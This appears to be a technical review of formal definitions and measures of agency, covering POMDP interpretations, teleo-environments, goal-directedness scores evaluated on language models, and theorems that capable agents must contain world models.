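Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, use this theory to define an agent. Dennett asked whether treating a system as rational helps to predict it. Biehl and Virgo assume that we already know how the system works inside, and ask whether we can consistently treat its internal states as beliefs. Their definition has five steps:

1. Describe the system as a stochastic Moore machine. This has a set of internal states, a rule that gives the probability of each next internal state from the current one and the input, and a rule ω that gives an output for each internal state.
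2. Propose a POMDP in which the machine's inputs are the observations and its outputs are the actions. The POMDP also has hidden states, transition probabilities, rewards and a discount factor.
3. Choose an interpretation map ψ, which assigns a belief ψ(m) about the hidden state to each internal state m.
4. Check that the beliefs follow Bayes' rule. If an input can take the machine from m to m′, then ψ(m′) must be the belief that results from updating ψ(m) on that input, given the machine's output. Inputs that are impossible according to the belief are exempt.
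5. Check that the machine always chooses the best action for its assigned belief, so that ω(m) = π*(ψ(m)), where π* is an optimal policy for the POMDP.

If the machine passes both checks, Biehl and Virgo call the machine and the POMDP together an agent.

A simple counter can pass. Suppose a wheel has five positions and starts at 0. It turns up one position for each report of a tiger on the left and down one for each report on the right. When it reaches either end, it opens a door and then returns to 0.

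| Position | Assigned belief that the tiger is on the left | Output |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.03 | open left |
| −1 | 0.15 | listen |
| 0 | 0.50 | listen |
| 1 | 0.85 | listen |
| 2 | 0.97 | open right |

The wheel's positions change exactly as Bayes' rule requires, and its outputs are optimal for the restarting game with gamma at 0.9, even though it contains no probabilities and does no multiplication. The Bayesian interpretation would fail if a single report on the right moved the wheel from 1 to −1, because one report is only strong enough to bring the belief back to 0.5.

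Biehl and Virgo's example is a machine based on a POMDP that Edward Sondik solved in 1978. The machine's internal state is a number m between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the probability that the POMDP is in the first of its two hidden states. The machine outputs 1 if m is below 0.1188 and 2 otherwise.

Suppose m is 0, so the machine outputs 1. Under the interpretation, the machine is certain that the current hidden state is the second one, and its action will lead to either hidden state with equal probability. An input of 1 then has probability 0.2 in the first state and 0.6 in the second. If the machine receives this input, Bayes' rule gives a new belief of 0.2/(0.2 + 0.6) = 0.25, and the machine's update rule also sets m to 0.25. An input of 2 would set m to 0.67. In both cases, the next output is 2.

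If the next input is 2, the machine's output depends on its belief m before that input. If m was 0.25, it falls to 0.110 and the machine outputs 1. If m was 0.67, it falls only to 0.127, still above the threshold, and the machine outputs 2. Someone who looked only at the latest input would find this inconsistent, but a single threshold on m explains both outputs.

Neither check involves the machine's real environment. The hidden states and rewards exist only in the interpretation, and the machine never observes the reward. So the wheel would pass even if its inputs came from a random number generator and its outputs weren't connected to any doors. Biehl and Virgo explain that they require an agent's beliefs to be consistent but not necessarily correct. They contrast this with work on the free energy principle, a theory from neuroscience, which usually derives a system's model of the world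 from the environment it is actually in. How the machine was made doesn't matter either, although it is decisive in the adaptation test of Kenton and colleagues.

Ignoring the real environment makes sense if we want to describe agents with mistaken beliefs. Someone who follows an out-of-date map is still trying to get somewhere. But the definition also requires exact Bayesian updating and optimal actions, a standard most people following a map would not meet. Biehl and Virgo acknowledge that they chose these assumptions for precision, not because they are realistic for living things.

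### How much does this freedom let in?

Suppose a system in the restarting tiger game always opens a door after one report. If the observer has to assume that reports are 85 per cent accurate, this behaviour isn't optimal. But if the observer can choose what the system believes about the reports' accuracy, a belief that they are 98 per cent accurate makes the same behaviour optimal, and the system looks overconfident instead of irrational.

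If we can choose the hidden state and the reward freely, even a music box can count as an agent. The hidden state could be the position of a drum that moves forward one notch at every step, with a reward of 1 for playing the note for the current position. We can then describe the music box as always knowing where the drum is and always playing the right note, even though the drum is actually part of the music box.

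The same method works for any deterministic Moore machine with finitely many possible inputs. The hidden state is a copy of the machine's internal state, all inputs are equally likely, and the reward is 1 for the machine's output in that state and 0 for any other. If we interpret the machine as certain of the hidden state at the start, it stays certain under Bayes' rule, because the current state and the input determine the next state. Its output is then the only optimal action at every step.

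This resembles the utility function that made a twitching creature optimal, but limiting rewards to states, which helped there, doesn't work here. That limit excluded two of the four simple policies in the two-state world because everyone agreed about what "stay" and "go" did. When the observer can also invent the environment, a hidden state can record whether the last action was the "right" one, so a reward that depends only on the state can favour any action the observer likes. The definition becomes selective only if we also limit the POMDPs, for example by requiring the observer to use the true accuracy of the reports.

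### Goals as events

McGregor and colleagues study this freedom. They consider only a system's policy and ignore its internal states. They replace the discounted sum of rewards with an event called success, which can happen at any step. A teleo-environment takes the system's actions and produces an observation, which the system receives, and a success signal, which it doesn't. A policy is optimal if it maximises the probability that success happens at least once, with no discount for later success.

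This kind of goal can lead to behaviour that seems to conflict with the evidence. Suppose Alice needs to get a message to Bob. She sends a copy that has a 0.9 probability of reaching him, but she gets no confirmation. If it reaches him, he leaves for the office, and otherwise he stays at home. She can send one more copy. Bob is probably at the office, but Alice should send the second copy to his home, because if he is at the office he already has the message. Sending it to his home makes success certain, while sending it to the office leaves the probability of success at 0.9.

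If Alice instead earned a reward of 1 for every delivery, with no discounting, sending the second copy to the office would be worth 1.8 in total and sending it home would be worth 1. An observer who assumed this reward would infer from her choice that she thought Bob was at home.

In *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove that if a policy is optimal for a teleo-environment, then after any number of steps it is still optimal for an updated version of that environment. The update uses Bayes' rule but assumes that success has not happened yet, whether or not it has. They call this value-laden filtering, because the goal affects the beliefs we attribute to the system. In Alice's case, it means treating her as certain that Bob is at home.

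Another interpretation uses ordinary updating. We can rewrite any teleo-environment so that success can happen only once, without changing the probability that any policy succeeds. Alice then believes with probability 0.9 that Bob is at the office, but a second delivery to him there doesn't count. The two interpretations fit her behaviour equally well but attribute different beliefs to her.

McGregor and colleagues also prove that a policy is uniquely optimal for some teleo-environment exactly when it is deterministic. Given a deterministic policy π, they construct an environment in which each step has a 3/4 chance of success as long as the system has done exactly what π would do. After any departure from π, success becomes impossible. Following π succeeds with probability 1, since the chances never run out. A policy that departs from π gets only finitely many chances, so it succeeds with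 a lower probability, such as 3/4 if it departs at its first action or 63/64 if it departs at its third. Random policies also have at least a trivial interpretation. For example, every policy is equally good in an environment where success is impossible.

McGregor and colleagues argue that this casts doubt on whether we can distinguish agents from non-agents by their behaviour, as Orseau and colleagues try to do. But the theorem applies only when any environment is allowed, so a method limited to four goals on a known grid can still distinguish between systems.

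McGregor and colleagues accept Dennett's point that the intentional stance is more useful for some systems than for others, but say that their theory can't yet rank the interpretations it allows. They doubt it would be very useful to explain a real system's behavior by saying it believes it will fail unless it acts exactly as it does. They suspect that a ranking might come from bounded rationality, which judges a system against others with similar limits, such as the same amount of memory.

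Their version of the absent-minded driver, a puzzle from decision theory, illustrates one difficulty with this idea. A motorway has an endless series of identical exits, and a driver with no memory needs to take the second. If the driver continues past each exit with probability p, the chance of taking the right one is p(1 − p). This chance peaks at 1/4 when p is 1/2, while either deterministic policy always fails. Tossing a fair coin at each exit is therefore the uniquely optimal memoryless policy, and we can interpret a driver who follows it as wanting the second exit. But once the driver has passed the first exit, the updated goal is to take the next one, and the best memoryless policy for that goal is to turn off with certainty. The driver still tosses the coin, so the original interpretation no longer fits.

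## How much do numerical scores of goal-directedness depend on the environment?

A policy either is or isn't optimal for some goal, but goal-directedness seems to come in degrees. A taxi driver who takes one wrong turn is still trying to reach the station. Researchers have therefore proposed numerical scores, and computing any of them requires specifying an environment.

### Drawing rewards at random

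Xu and Rivera start from an MDP without its reward function and compare two ways of producing a policy. One is to pick an action for each state at random. The other is to draw a reward function at random and solve for the optimal policy. The score of a policy π is

G(π) = P(π | random reward, then solve) / P(π | random actions)

A score of 4 means that solving for a random reward produces the policy π four times as often as picking actions at random does. Each reward is drawn independently and uniformly between −1 and 1. Rewards can be assigned to states or to transitions, which are steps from one state to another or back to the same one.

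In the two-state world, random actions produce each of the four simple policies with probability 1/4, so a policy's score is four times its chance of being optimal for a random reward. If rewards depend only on states, stay/go is optimal when A has the higher reward, which happens half the time, and go/stay is optimal when B does. Each therefore scores 4 × 1/2 = 2. Stay/stay and go/go score 0 because they are optimal only if the two rewards are exactly equal.

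With rewards on transitions, the answer depends on gamma. Let a and b be the rewards for staying at A and at B, c the reward for moving from A to B, and d the reward for moving back. As before, we can rescale them to lie between 0 and 1.

When gamma is close to 0, only the next reward matters, so the system should stay at A if a is greater than c, and stay at B if b is greater than d. Each condition holds half the time, independently of the other, so every policy is optimal a quarter of the time and scores 1.

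When gamma is close to 1, the optimal policy depends on the long-run average reward per step. Remaining at A earns a per step, remaining at B earns b, and alternating earns m = (c + d)/2 on average. Stay/go is optimal if a is the largest of these, because a system that starts at B should move to A. Go/stay is optimal if b is the largest, and go/go if m is. Stay/stay is again optimal only if there is an exact tie.

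For a given m, the chance that a and b are both smaller is m². The average of m² is the square of its mean, 1/4, plus its variance. A single reward has a variance of 1/12, and averaging two of them halves this to 1/24, so

P(go/go is optimal) = 1/4 + 1/24 = 7/24

This gives go/go a score of 7/6. The remaining probability of 17/24 is split equally between stay/go and go/stay, so each scores 4 × 17/48 = 17/12.

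| Policy | State rewards | Transition rewards, gamma near 0 | Transition rewards, gamma 0.9 | Transition rewards, gamma near 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stay/go | 2 | 1 | 1.36 | 17/12 (1.42) |
| go/stay | 2 | 1 | 1.36 | 17/12 (1.42) |
| go/go | 0 | 1 | 1.17 | 7/6 (1.17) |
| stay/stay | 0 | 1 | 0.12 | 0 |

Every policy is optimal for some reward on transitions, but the score can still separate policies because it counts how many rewards each one is optimal for. This works only if the system looks ahead. Xu and Rivera offer a loose argument that short-sighted policies will tend to get low scores. In the two-state world, though, a discount factor gamma near 0 gives every policy the same score, so the measure is uninformative.

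Larger worlds have too many policies to calculate the score directly, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier on an equal mixture of solved and random policies. If the classifier gives a policy probability p of being solved, then by Bayes' rule the policy's score is p/(1 − p). For example, a probability of 0.8 gives a score of 4.

They tested this on 10,000 random MDPs with 10 states, 4 actions and a discount factor (gamma) of 0.9. Actions were deterministic, and every state had at least one self-loop, an action that left the system where it was. They put random rewards on a random number of transitions, solved half of the MDPs, and chose policies at random for the other half. Whether a policy used self-loops best predicted its label (solved or random), followed by the number of onward moves available from the states it visited, and then how long it took to start repeating itself. Solved policies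 used fewer self-loops and kept more moves available, which fits what Turner and colleagues proved about optimal policies keeping options open.

The design of these worlds helps explain why self-loops were so useful. A random policy picks the guaranteed self-loop in about a quarter of the states and gets stuck in any of those it reaches, while an optimal policy gets stuck only where staying is worthwhile.

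Without the guaranteed self-loops, the difference nearly disappeared. When Xu and Rivera gave the transitions random probabilities and found the optimal policies for 10,000 random rewards, the most common optimal policy came up only one to three times. They concluded that the optimal policies were spread roughly evenly over all policies. But if these worlds were also the same size, each had about a million deterministic policies, and 10,000 draws from a moderately uneven distribution would give similar counts.

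A harder test used Taxi, a game with 500 states in which a taxi collects and delivers a passenger. The classifiers learned to separate policies trained on different kinds of random reward. But when Xu and Rivera changed 70 to 80 actions in a trained policy so that the taxi got stuck in loops, the policy's score barely changed. Reducing how often the taxi stood still raised the score above that of the original policy. The classifiers had probably learned to detect how often the taxi stands still. Xu and Rivera call these results inconclusive.

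### Sparse rewards and dense rewards

A random reward on every transition is dense and takes a long list to describe. Xu and Rivera also consider sparse rewards, which are close to zero except on a few transitions. These are simpler to describe, and an optimal policy for them should have to look further ahead, since it may need many unrewarded steps to reach a reward.

Suppose only one transition in the two-state world has a substantial reward, which is equally likely to be positive or negative. The others have tiny random rewards that only break ties. There are then eight equally likely cases, and where the table gives two policies, each is optimal half the time. The results are the same for any fixed gamma between 0 and 1, as long as the tiny rewards are small enough.

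| Transition with the reward | If positive | If negative |
|---|---|---|
| staying at A | stay/go | go/stay or go/go |
| staying at B | go/stay | stay/go or go/go |
| moving from A to B | go/go | stay/stay or stay/go |
| moving from B to A | go/go | stay/stay or go/stay |

Go/go is optimal in three of the eight cases, so it scores 1.5. Stay/go and go/stay score 1 each, and stay/stay scores 0.5. The patrol (go/go) now scores higher than the policies that settle in one state, because its route includes two of the four transitions. If rewards depend on states instead, making them sparse changes nothing. A reward or penalty at a single state still makes either stay/go or go/stay optimal, and both still score 2.

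Xu and Rivera also suggest dividing a policy's probability under sparse rewards by its probability under dense rewards, to measure how sparse a goal the policy suits, given that it suits some goal. At gamma 0.9, this gives 0.74 for stay/go and go/stay, 1.3 for go/go and 4.3 for stay/stay. Stay/stay, which never moves, would then be the most goal-directed of the four policies, because dense rewards hardly ever make it optimal, whereas a single penalty for moving often does.

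In the experiments with 10 states, the classifiers could not reliably make this distinction. An early test on language models was more successful. Xu and Rivera trained copies of LLaMA-2-7B on mathematics problems. Some copies learned from every token (a word or part of a word) and others from only one or ten random tokens per text. A classifier that read the models' internal activations put them in the right order, even on a second set of problems. But learning from fewer tokens is only analogous to having a sparse reward, and the classifier may have detected traces of the training method.

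### Comparing explanations of a recorded path

Random rewards test a whole policy, including what it would do in states it never visits. Orseau and colleagues instead base the probability that a system is an agent on a record of its behaviour. Their grid with four balloons determines which moves are best for each goal and which observations a device could respond to.

The table gives the negative logarithm of the probability of the triangle's moves under each family of explanations. Lower numbers mean a better fit, and each difference of 1 multiplies the odds in favor of the better-fitting family by about 2.7.

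| What the triangle did | Device | Agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | device |
| went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | agent |
| reached a balloon by a long detour | 83.5 | 72.0 | agent |
| turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | device |
| moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | device |

The detour took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, yet the odds in favour of an agent were about 100,000 to 1, compared with about 900 to 1 for the direct route. Orseau and colleagues attribute the higher odds to the balloon being hard to reach, which made up for the wasted steps. The odds therefore depend on the layout of the walls, and a similar detour across an open room would have been much weaker evidence of an agent.

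The method gave the random walk a 0.92 probability of being a device, although neither the agent family nor the device family explained it well. The method has to divide all the probability between the two families, so a system that resembles neither still gets a confident-looking score.

In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon but changed course for a different one before arriving. Agents with a single fixed goal fitted this path worse than devices did, scoring 92.1 against 64.5, where lower is better. Orseau and colleagues then allowed agents to change their goal occasionally, which improved the agent score to 30.3, so the triangle was now classified as an agent. The triangle, its path and the grid were the same in both calculations, and the score changed because the observer considered a larger set of possible problems.

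### Predicting actions from a utility function

A score can also measure how much a goal helps to predict what a system does. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines such a score, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), where entropy means randomness. For each achievable level of expected utility, the method uses the most random policy that achieves that level. These policies serve as predictions for systems that pursue the same goal with different degrees of competence, without assuming anything else about the systems.

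In an MDP, there is one such policy for each value of a rationality parameter β. When β is 0, it picks actions at random, and as β grows it increasingly favours the better ones. If there are m actions, the score for a known utility function is

MEG(π) = max over β of E[Σ (ln π_β(action | state) − ln(1/m))]

where the sum is over the system's decisions and the average is over what happens when it follows π. The score is the improvement in prediction over guessing at random.

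For example, suppose a mouse can see whether cheese is on its left or right, and moves towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction also gives "towards" a probability of 0.8, and its average log-probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Giving each direction a probability of 0.5 yields an average of ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

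Doubling the utility of the cheese doesn't change the score, because halving β gives the same predictions. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, since β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues note that the score reflects how unlikely the behaviour is to be accidental, and that anyone who dislikes this can make the score negative for policies that do worse than chance.

If a system's actions cannot affect the utility, the score is zero. Suppose we ask whether the mouse is trying to make it rain. Every policy leads to the same expected amount of rain, and the most random of these policies chooses every action with equal probability. The hypothesis that the mouse is trying to make it rain therefore predicts the mouse's actions no better than random guessing, even if the mouse always runs to the left.

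When nobody knows the utility function, MacDermott and colleagues take the highest score that any function in a chosen class achieves, such as the class of all utility functions of the states. If the class also includes functions of the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, so they exclude those functions. Conversely, a system can look aimless if the observer overlooks variables that its goal depends on.

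MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect a distant outcome only through a nearer one, it scores at least as high for the nearer one. A system working towards a state of the world next week must therefore also appear to be working towards a state of the world tomorrow, provided that the description of tomorrow is complete enough. This gives some protection against measuring goal-directedness at the wrong time.

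The measure was tested in CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid where the system walks from one corner to another beside a cliff. Wind pushes it an extra square towards the cliff with probability 0.3. The goal gives a reward of 10, the cliff −10, and every other square −1. One experiment enlarged the goal from one square to four and scored the optimal policy at each size.

| Squares in the goal | MEG for the actual reward | MEG for the best-fitting utility of the states |
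|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The system was always optimal, but its score for the actual reward roughly halved as the target grew. More policies do well when the target is large, so doing well is weaker evidence of a goal. The score for the best-fitting utility function stayed high because the system always headed for the nearest goal squares, and it is harder to do well on a utility function that rewards only those squares.

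In the top row, the best-fitting score is lower than the score for the actual reward. This shouldn't happen if the class includes that reward, since the best score in a class is at least as high as any other in it. The search probably failed to find the best function here, and MacDermott and colleagues warn that it gives only a lower bound.

The other experiment mixed random actions into an optimal policy. With 10 per cent randomness, the score was 2.4 for the actual reward and 26.1 for the best-fitting one. Both scores approached zero as randomness increased. The gap between them may come from the cliff, because a single β has to account for every mistake, and with a β high enough to explain most of the good moves, a step off the cliff would almost never happen.

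Scores from different environments are hard to compare. The maximum is ln m per decision, where m is the number of available actions, so ten choices between four actions allow a score of 13.9, while one choice between two actions allows only 0.69. A longer task gives the system more opportunities to show that it has a goal. The score also counts only the states that the system visits, so two policies that differ only in their first move can lead to different parts of the environment and get very different scores.

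### Correcting for what the system can do

A system may fail to reach a goal because it isn't trying or because it isn't able to. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. Their score is

GD = (actual return − random return) / (best return for its ability − random return)

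where a return is an average total reward. A score of 1 means that the system makes full use of its abilities, 0 means that it does no better than chance, and a negative score means that it does worse.

Suppose the two-state world starts at A 70 per cent of the time, and the system gets a reward of 1 if it is at A after one action. Random actions earn 0.5 on average, and always staying earns 0.7. A system that can see its state can earn 1, so it scores 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 if it always stays. A blind system can earn at most 0.7, so it scores 0.2/0.2 = 1 for the same behaviour.

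For language models, nobody can simply look up the best return for a given ability. Everitt and colleagues estimate it by testing the parts of a task separately. Their environment contains three to five blocks with heights between 5 and 10 centimetres, and four main tasks:

- **Information gathering:** build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using noisy measurements of their heights.
- **Cognitive effort:** divide blocks of known height into two towers that are as nearly equal as possible.
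- **Plan and execute:** choose such a division and build it, while random actions and irrelevant text from Wikipedia sometimes interfere.
- **Combined task:** do all of this without being told the heights.

The score for information gathering starts with a separate test in which the model measures a single block and its errors are recorded. A simulation then adds errors of this size to the blocks' true heights and builds a tower from the two that seem tallest. The average height of these simulated towers is what the model should achieve if it measures as carefully as it did in the test.

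The tests, run in March and April 2025, covered eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Most did not make full use of their abilities, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, remarked that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. Conversation length alone did not generally explain the decline, because the Gemini models mostly did better when led through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation.

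Correcting for ability changed which models looked impressive. GPT-4o built towers almost perfectly when that was its only task, but did no better than other models when it also had to plan them, so its score was lower than its results alone would suggest. The models ranked fairly similarly across the four tasks. But several got full marks on the cognitive effort task and fell short on others, so testing only cognitive effort would not have revealed their shortfalls.

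The correction depends on the models trying their best in the separate tests. In one of these, Gemini 1.5 Flash stopped after three measurements, about 0.2 centimetres from the true height, although there was no limit on how many it could take. A model that is careless there too will seem less able and more goal-directed than it is. Everitt and colleagues assume that small tasks need less motivation than large ones. But they also use the number of measurements in the separate test as an alternative sign of goal-directedness, so it is hard to treat accuracy in that test as a measure of ability alone.

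The score measures only how well a model pursues the goal in its instructions. If developers also trained the model to keep its answers short, stopping early could serve that goal instead. The same caution applies to humans and animals, which balance any task against saving energy.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines both the behaviour and the internal representations of GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, as it navigates to a goal in grids that vary in size and number of walls. The share of its moves that were optimal fell as the grids got larger and had more walls. An observer who equated goal-directedness with optimal moves would have to conclude that the model was less goal-directed in larger grids, even though the instruction to reach the goal never changed.

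Arghal and colleagues then changed the grids without changing their difficulty. Reflecting a grid, rotating it, transposing it, or swapping the start and the goal made no statistically significant difference. Leaving a useless key in the grid had more effect. When the model needed the key to open a door, it always collected it and reached the goal. With the door removed, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and three-quarters of its suboptimal moves went towards the key. The model may have treated keys as worth having, or it may have misunderstood the task, and we can't tell which from its moves alone.

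Arghal and colleagues let the model see the whole grid throughout, partly because language models, including leading ones, had performed poorly when they could see only part of a grid, for instance by needlessly retracing their steps. With a partial view, it would have been hard to distinguish a lack of ability from a lack of goal-directedness. They also trained small networks to decode the model's internal activations, and recovered a rough map that included the model's position and the goal. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map, so some moves that are mistakes on the real grid may be sensible on the map.

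### One policy in four environments

To compare the four scores, we keep the policy fixed at stay/go and change only the environment. An experimenter runs 20 trials, 10 starting from A and 10 from B. The system acts once in each trial, and the utility depends only on where the system ends up. For the scores that need a known goal, the goal is to end at A.

To apply the method of Orseau and colleagues, suppose that a device can have any probability of staying in each state, and that an agent wants to end at A or at B and has an error rate anywhere from 0 to 1. The device family gives ten identical choices in each state a probability of 1/11 × 1/11 = 1/121. The agent family gives the same 20 choices a probability of 1/21. The probability that the system is an agent is therefore 121/142, or about 0.85.

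| Score of stay/go | Ordinary world | Every trial starts at A | Effects of the actions swapped | Actions have no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Rivera, state rewards | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Orseau and colleagues | 0.85 | 0.5 | 0.85 | close to 0 |
| MEG for ending at A | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Everitt and colleagues | 1 | 1 | −1 | undefined |

If every trial starts at A, the stay/go and stay/stay policies behave identically, so three of the scores are the same for both. The score from random rewards still differs (2 and 0) because it uses the action that each policy specifies for B. Calculating that score requires knowing the policy, not just its behaviour.

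When the actions have no effect, the measures in the table fail in different ways. Every policy is optimal for every state reward, so solving for a reward with ties broken at random is the same as picking actions at random, and the ratio is 1. An agent would have no reason to prefer either action, so the regular choices are evidence of a device. MEG is zero for the same reason as in the example of the mouse and the rain. The ratio of Everitt and colleagues becomes 0/0, because the best possible return is no higher than the return from random actions.

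Making actions less reliable does not necessarily reduce the scores. If each action works only 80 per cent of the time and otherwise does what the other action would have done, every number in the first column stays the same. The numbers are also unchanged at 51 per cent, even though the system then has almost no influence over where it ends up. In single-action trials, these scores depend on which action is better, not on how much better it is.

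Swapping the effects sends the system to B every time. Xu and Rivera's measure and Orseau and colleagues' measure treat A and B as equally acceptable goals, so their scores don't change. MEG doesn't change either unless we add the minus sign for doing worse than chance. A system whose goal was to end at A would switch to go/stay after the swap and score 2, 0.85, 0.69 and 1. Only Everitt and colleagues' measure and the signed version of MEG distinguish this system from one that keeps following stay/go, because both hold the goal fixed while the environment changes.

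## Which environments force a successful policy to contain a model of the world?

Goal-directedness scores describe a system's behaviour. Dovetail's agent structure problem is whether a system that behaves well must also be built like an agent. *General agents contain world models* partly answers this for one component, the world model. It proves that if a policy achieves a wide enough range of goals in an environment, anyone who can query the policy can work out the environment's approximate transition probabilities.

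People have disagreed for decades about whether intelligent behaviour requires a model. Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so a system can act well just by responding to what it senses. Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem of 1970 is supposed to show the opposite, that any good controller of a system must be a model of it. According to *General agents contain world models*, the theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, a controller that makes its environment as predictable as possible must have a deterministic policy. That policy could be to take the same action in every state.

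### Reading a probability from a bet

The newer theorem concerns a single environment, a controlled Markov process whose state the system can see. The process has finitely many states, at least two actions and transition probabilities that don't change over time. It must also be "communicating", which means that some sequence of actions can lead from any state to any other.

The system has a deterministic goal-conditioned policy, which takes a history and a goal and returns an action. The simplest goals are to reach a certain state or take a certain action now, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of these simple goals, and its depth, n, is the number of subgoals it contains. Goals can also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a fixed series of operations or find an engineer and raise the alarm.

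The theorem allows for imperfect policies. A policy has failure rate δ if its chance of achieving each goal is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. For example, if δ is 0.2 and the best policy achieves a goal 90 per cent of the time, a policy with that failure rate must achieve it at least 72 per cent of the time.

The proof uses goals that make the system place a bet. Suppose that in the two-state world "go" takes the system from B to A with probability p and otherwise leaves it at B. The system starts at A, and its goal is to do one of the following:

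- choose "stay" first, then try "go" from B ten times and succeed at most k times
- choose "go" first, then try "go" from B ten times and succeed more than k times

After its first action, the system can't influence how many attempts succeed. All it can do is keep returning to B and trying again, so it should bet on the likelier result. If p is 0.8, the chances are:

| k | At most k successes | More than k successes | Best first action |
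|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.121 | 0.879 | go |
| 7 | 0.322 | 0.678 | go |
| 8 | 0.624 | 0.376 | stay |
| 9 | 0.893 | 0.107 | stay |

An observer who doesn't know p can estimate it by raising k from 0 until the system's first action changes. An optimal system switches at the median number of successes, which is 8 here, and dividing 8 by the ten attempts gives an estimate of 0.8.

A less reliable system may bet wrongly when the odds are close. With δ at 0.5, it could choose "more than 8", because 0.376 is more than half of 0.624. The observer would then see the switch at 9 and estimate p as 0.9. But the system couldn't also choose "more than 9", because 0.107 is far less than half of 0.893, so the failure rate limits the error in the estimate.

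Each attempt adds two subgoals, one for trying the action and one for its outcome, and the first action adds another, so ten attempts make a goal of depth 21. If the failure rate holds for all goals up to depth n, the estimate p̂ satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For p = 0.5 and a failure rate of δ = 0, the largest possible error is 0.1 at depth 51 and 0.05 at depth 201. Raising δ to 0.99 makes this bound ten times as large at any given depth, but it still falls to 0.05 at depth 20,001. Even a system that usually fails must therefore encode an accurate model if it keeps the same failure rate on very long goals.

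Keeping the same failure rate across all goals is hard, however. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) considers deterministic policies that depend only on the goal and the current state. It proves that for any such policy that isn't optimal, and any failure rate below 1, there is some goal, possibly a very deep one, on which the policy does worse. This can happen because small shortfalls multiply. If a system's route works 0.9 times as often as the best one, and the system must use it seven times in a row, it has less than half the best chance of success. The recovery theorem still holds because its proof needs competence only on about n well-chosen bets for each transition.

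Even an optimal system can act as if a rare event never happens. If "go" works with probability p = 0.005, the chance of no successes in 100 attempts is about 0.61, so the system bets on "at most 0", exactly as it would if "go" never worked. Only longer goals would reveal the difference.

### Immediate goals reveal only an order

The bound is uninformative at depth 1, and a second theorem shows that a better proof would not change this. The theorem covers immediate goals, which require the system to be in one of a set of states after the next action. A policy can be optimal for every such goal even if its choices put no limit on any single transition probability.

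If the goal is to be at A next and the system chooses "go" from B, we learn only that "go" is at least as likely as "stay" to lead to A. The two probabilities could be 0.9 and 0.1, or 0.02 and 0.01. The proof uses an environment in which all actions have the same effects. Every choice is then optimal whatever the shared probabilities are, so we can't infer them from the system's choices.

A second attempt changes this. Suppose the system prefers a bet on two successes in a row to a bet on one failure. Then p² is at least 1 − p, so p is at least about 0.62.

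Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, builds a complete method from bets of this kind. The original bets are complicated because "at most 8 successes in ten attempts" covers 1,013 different orders of success and failure. Cifuentes uses only two sequences per goal, a run of r successes or a run of s failures. If p is the chance of success, these have probabilities pʳ and (1 − p)ˢ. When p is 0.8, an optimal system prefers seven successes in a row to one failure (0.210 against 0.2), but not eight (0.168). These two choices show that p is between about 0.797 and 0.812. For deterministic policies with a failure rate below 1/2, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to (log n)/n, which is faster than 1/√n.

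### Extracting models from trained agents

The experiments in *General agents contain world models* also compared runs of successes with runs of failures. The researchers generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action had at most five possible outcomes in each state. Their agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement, with ten agents for each amount of experience. The researchers then used only the agents' first actions to estimate every transition probability. These were the average errors for some of the settings:

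| Steps of experience | Goals up to depth 10 | Up to depth 50 | Up to depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Increasing the goal depth beyond 50 hardly helped. Presumably the bets already showed the agents' beliefs quite precisely, and the remaining error was in the beliefs themselves.

Every agent failed completely on some goals, so none met the theorem's condition for any failure rate below 1. The method still worked, which suggests that good average performance may be enough. But the agents were model-based: each one estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and used the estimates to calculate its bets. The experiment therefore shows that an observer can recover a model from the behaviour of an agent that has one, but doesn't test whether a system trained without an explicit model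 would acquire one.

In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) proves a version of the theorem for average performance that covers policies that choose at random. To estimate p, the proof adds up the probabilities that the system bets on "more than k" for each value of k, makes a small correction, and divides by the number of attempts. In the example with ten attempts, an optimal system makes this bet eight times, for k from 0 to 7.

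Averaging weakens the bound. In the original bound, longer goals can make the error as small as we like for any fixed failure rate below 1, but in Nayebi's, part of the error depends on the average shortfall and stays the same for longer goals. This makes sense because a system could have a good average while being badly wrong about a few transitions.

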